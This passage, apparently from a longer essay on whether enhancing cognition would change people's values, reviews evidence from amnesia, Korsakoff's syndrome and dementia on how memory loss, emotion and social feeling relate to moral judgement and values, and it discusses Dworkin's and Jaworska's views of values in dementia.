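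Cabrera also points out that values influence which enhancements people want. Experiments remove this influence by assigning people at random. Outside the laboratory, an ambitious lawyer may choose a drug for concentration while a monk chooses a practice that deepens reflection. Each might then use the new ability to pursue the goals that led them to choose it, so their values could move further apart even if neither intervention changed the average volunteer's values.

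## What memory loss and dementia do to values

Drugs and training have produced only small gains in ability, but injury and disease can cause large losses. A head injury can destroy someone's memory of every event in their life, and dementia gradually weakens memory, language and planning. If values depended closely on memory or general ability, these losses should change what people care about.

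### Do losses mirror gains?

Drawing conclusions about enhancement from cases of memory loss and dementia means assuming that gaining an ability would change a person's values only if losing it would change them too.

One problem is that patients' values can change for reasons other than the cognitive loss itself. Brain damage rarely affects only one ability, and a patient may also lose a job, a driving licence and most of their independence. Those losses might make them value security more, however well they could still think.

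A loss might also leave values alone even though ability had shaped them, because people may need an ability to acquire a value but not to keep it. Suppose that a person's attachment to tradition falls each year in proportion to A, their capacity to learn from what happens to them:

attachment after t years = starting attachment − c × A × t

If c is 0.02 standard deviations a year, an ordinary person's values (A = 1) shift by 0.2 standard deviations in ten years. The values of someone whose capacity doubled would shift by 0.4, and those of someone who lost it completely would not shift at all. A researcher who studied only the last person might conclude that memory and learning don't affect values, although in this model they cause all of the change.

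### People who cannot recall their own past

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which is memory of events a person has lived through, from memory of facts. Kent Cochrane, whom researchers called K.C., lost his episodic memory but kept most of his memory of facts. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) describes how a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30, left him unable to relive any event from his past or imagine one in his future. His IQ stayed in the average range, and he could still play chess and the piano. Tests showed that his social and moral decision-making was preserved.

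His personality also changed. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he and others described him as thrill-seeking and extroverted before the accident, but afterwards he was reserved and rarely started a conversation, though he was friendly and polite. In Schwartz's terms, he may have come to value stimulation less. Memory loss could explain this, since someone who can't look forward to a party or remember it afterwards has less reason to go. But the accident also damaged his left amygdala, which is important for emotion, and part of his left orbitofrontal cortex, which is important for emotion and social behaviour.

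Another famous patient, H.M., lost the ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery for epilepsy. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* quotes the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who wrote that H.M.'s beliefs, desires and values were always present and that he had high moral standards. He told her he was glad that what his surgeon learned from him had helped others. These are anecdotes, and nobody had measured his values before the operation.

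People with amnesia also seem to know what they are like. A student known as W.J. lost her memory of about six months, including her first semester at university, after a head injury. She rated her own traits five days later and again on a second occasion. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* reports that several studies of such patients found that losing episodic memory had no real effect on how they judged themselves. A man known as D.B., who had profound amnesia after a cardiac arrest, described his own traits consistently, and his description agreed fairly well with his daughter's.

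People can know that they are generous or stubborn without recalling past events. But this self-knowledge doesn't show that their character stayed the same, because a person could describe it accurately after it had changed. K.C. seems to have learned some facts about his own traits after his accident. The philosopher Carl Craver, in an abstract published by Washington University in St. Louis, adds that people with episodic amnesia show pride, shame and regret. These emotions require people to hold themselves to some standard, so at least some of their standards must remain.

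### Moral dilemmas and the hippocampus

Tests of moral judgement give less clear results. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) compared five men who had damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain with 11 healthy men of similar age and intelligence. People need the hippocampus to remember events and picture scenes. The researchers asked all the men what they would do in 50 invented situations.

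Hardly anyone in either group would do something terrible for a selfish reason, such as leaving an injured hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats. The groups differed on 13 harder dilemmas. In one, a submarine is running out of oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting a sailor who is already dying. The patients chose to sacrifice someone 34% of the time, compared with 65% for the healthy men. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 51 percentage points, around the observed 31.

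The patients might have come to care more about not killing, or less about the people who would be saved. Or, as McCormick and colleagues suggest, they may have cared about the crew as much as anyone but been unable to picture the rescue vividly. Most of the healthy men said they had pictured the scene in detail, felt how terrible the killing would be, and then thought about the lives it would save. The patients mostly said they had followed a gut feeling, and their skin showed stronger signs of emotion.

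If so, the patients weighed things as they had before, but lacked the vividness that Brandt thought rational desire requires. The explanation is still a guess, because a weaker imagination might just as easily have made the killing seem less awful. McCormick and colleagues suggest showing patients the scene and leaving it in view, to see whether their answers become more typical.

Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016), whose patients included K.C., did not find this reluctance in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*. McCormick and colleagues point out that Craver's team asked what was morally acceptable, which may provoke less emotion than asking "what would you do?" They also note that some of these patients may have had amygdala damage.

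A later study supports the second explanation. In *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021) put the question to amnesic patients in both a personal and an abstract form, and the wording made no difference. All but one of the patients were less willing than healthy people to accept harm for a greater good, and they found the actions more emotionally intense. The exception had damage extending into the amygdala on both sides. One patient is weak evidence, but K.C., whose amygdala was also damaged, fits the same pattern.

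Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition, has been studied in larger groups. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* compared 20 patients with 20 healthy people on moral dilemmas. When most people's intuition was to act, about 65% of the patients' answers and 66% of the healthy people's answers followed it. When the intuition was to refuse, about 74% of answers in both groups followed it.

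The patients in *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?* judged immoral acts less wrong than healthy people did, by about 0.8 standard deviations when they imagined committing the acts themselves. They said they would commit about five of the acts on average, compared with two for the healthy group. Memory loss is only one possible reason, because Korsakoff's syndrome often impairs self-control too, and some patients had broken the law before they became ill.

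The relatives of McCormick's five patients also noticed changes in daily life, rating the men as more easily overwhelmed, more dependent and more withdrawn than before. A man who knows he will forget a conversation may avoid company without valuing his friends any less.

### Three diseases, as families see them

Dementia is much more common than pure amnesia, and which abilities it damages depends on its cause. Frontotemporal dementia often begins with a loss of empathy and restraint, while Alzheimer's disease typically begins with memory loss. Motor neurone disease mainly affects control of the muscles.

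Strohminger and Nichols (2015) used this contrast in a survey of 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, recruited through online support groups. They asked how much the patient still seemed like the same person and how deep the changes were.

| Disease | Families | What it mainly damages | "Same person underneath" (1 to 5) | Depth of change (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor neurone disease | 58 | Movement | 4.2 | 54 |
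| Alzheimer's disease | 114 | Memory, then other abilities | 3.4 | 75 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 76 | Empathy and social behaviour | 3.0 | 81 |

The three diseases interfered with daily life about equally, so severity does not explain the order. Families saw the most change in people with frontotemporal dementia, the disease that most directly damages social feeling. But on the combined identity questions, Alzheimer's differed from frontotemporal dementia by 0.45 standard deviations and from motor neurone disease by 1.05. A general decline in mental ability therefore went with a large change in how people seemed, even where the loss of social feeling was not the main symptom.

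Relatives also rated how much the patient had changed on traits such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and on traits less closely tied to morality, such as curiosity and humour. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted whether the patient seemed like a different person. Moral change was by far the best predictor, at 0.73 on a scale where 0 means no relationship, while memory loss was at −0.03. Among the Alzheimer's families alone, the figures were 0.52 for moral change and 0.28 for memory loss. The figure for memory loss was not statistically significant, but it is too large to dismiss in a sample of 114.

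These results show which changes matter to families, but not whether memory loss contributes to changes in moral character. The −0.03 is only the direct effect of memory loss, among patients with the same amount of moral change. If memory loss also shifted moral traits by 0.5, it would have an indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.73 ≈ 0.37.

Moral traits are closer to values than personality is, but relatives can only infer them from behaviour. A man with frontotemporal dementia who takes sweets from a shop may no longer care about honesty, or he may still think stealing is wrong and be unable to stop himself.

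Studies of moral judgement suggest that dementia can affect more than self-control. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a review, reports that people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia often judge accidents to be deliberate and failed attempts to hurt someone to be permissible. They are also more willing to harm one person to help several others. The review attributes this to blunted emotion and empathy rather than a general loss of planning and control. Alzheimer's disease affected moral decisions less.

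Motor neurone disease, also called amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), is an imperfect comparison. *Unraveling Moral Reasoning in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* found that some patients have trouble recognising emotions, which may influence their moral judgements. In *The association between lifelong personality and clinical phenotype in the FTD-ALS spectrum*, a small study of personality before and after illness, caregivers rated people with motor neurone disease as even kinder than they used to be. That might be a response to being ill and needing help, which would change how a person treats others without changing their intelligence.

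### Asking people with dementia what matters to them

Relatives may exaggerate a change or miss one, so some researchers have asked the patients themselves. In a 2001 study by Lynn Feinberg and Carol Whitlatch, about 50 people with mild to moderate cognitive impairment gave consistent answers about their preferences and everyday choices when asked more than once. Michele Karel and colleagues (2007) asked older people with and without dementia about their values regarding quality of life and medical care, and repeated some of the questions nine months later. The people with dementia were generally about as consistent as the others.

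In an ordinary survey, a healthy person may give the same answer twice because they remember the first one. Someone with dementia is much less likely to remember it, so if their answers are consistent, they presumably come from something that lasts, such as a settled preference.

However, nine months is a short time in a disease that can last a decade, and a person whose values had changed before the first interview would still look consistent. Both studies also dealt with care and daily life, so they could have missed changes in other values. For example, a woman might reliably say that she wants to stay at home but have lost interest in politics.

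### Jaworska and Dworkin

Scholars disagree about whether these answers express values at all. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a good meal, from critical interests, a person's convictions about what makes their life good. Carter explains in *Still There* that, on Dworkin's account, people in the later stages of dementia can no longer form authentic values because they cannot reflect on their lives as a whole.

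Dworkin discussed a woman named Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease and seemed very happy with simple pleasures. If she had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any other illness if she developed dementia, and she now had pneumonia, Dworkin would follow the document. He thought this respected her autonomy and served her interests, since her only critical interests were those she had formed before the dementia.

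In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) disputes a premise of each argument. She denies that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and she denies that autonomy requires a view of one's whole life. The Justice's *Who decides now?* (2025) summarises her test as the ability to go on caring about something in a meaningful way. One of her cases, from the psychologist Steven Sabat, is a retired academic with Alzheimer's who had little interest in the games at his day centre but cared a great deal about helping with Sabat's research, which he considered worth doing and not merely pleasant.

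The case shows that someone can rank activities by their worth after losing much of their memory. Dworkin could reply that the man was still acting on convictions he had formed as a healthy scientist. To answer that, Jaworska needs examples of people who come to value something new after they can no longer grasp their lives as a whole. A better example would be a patient who had never cared for animals but now worried about the centre's cat, even on days when he didn't see it.

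Their disagreement affects what counts as a change in values. Suppose a devout man with advanced dementia stops caring about prayer and becomes devoted to the garden. On Jaworska's view, his values may have changed. On Dworkin's, he has a new pleasure, and his values are either the same as before or gone. Carter, who used to look after people with dementia, was struck by how certain their families were that such changes did not reflect the real person. Carter points out that events change everyone's character. Families might be just as quick to say that an enhanced relative was no longer herself.

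### Emotion, reasoning and what losses cannot show

Together, the cases suggest that values depend more on the brain systems behind emotion and social feeling than on episodic memory. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps bring emotion into decisions, provides further evidence. *Comparing and Contrasting* reports that people with this damage hardly changed their opinion of someone after learning he had done something wrong, while people with hippocampal damage changed theirs even more than healthy people did.

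The evidence about reasoning is much weaker. K.C. had an average IQ, and McCormick's patients were as intelligent as the men they were compared with, so neither shows what happens to values when intelligence falls. Alzheimer's disease impairs reasoning, and families reported deep changes, but the disease damages too much else for anyone to say which loss was responsible.

If the pattern holds, a drug that improved only Ruth's memory might change her values very little at first, but one that also dulled or sharpened her sympathy could change them without making her any cleverer.

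W.J. comes closest to a real gain because her memory returned. Her view of her own character did not change when it did, but she only regained what she had a week before. Ruth would gain abilities she had never had, and these could show her new things worth valuing, as geometry did. If she had developed dementia before she opened her daughter's textbook, nobody could have learned from her decline that she would have loved proofs.

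Studying memory loss could still help test whether memory speeds up changes in values. Researchers could give a values questionnaire every few years to people with lasting amnesia and to healthy people of the same age and background. If people need memory to revise their values, the values of those with amnesia should change less over a decade, and a drug that improved memory might then make values change faster. If both groups' values changed by the same amount, memory would matter less than it does in the model at the start of this section. Lasting amnesia is rare, so several hospitals would have to pool their patients.
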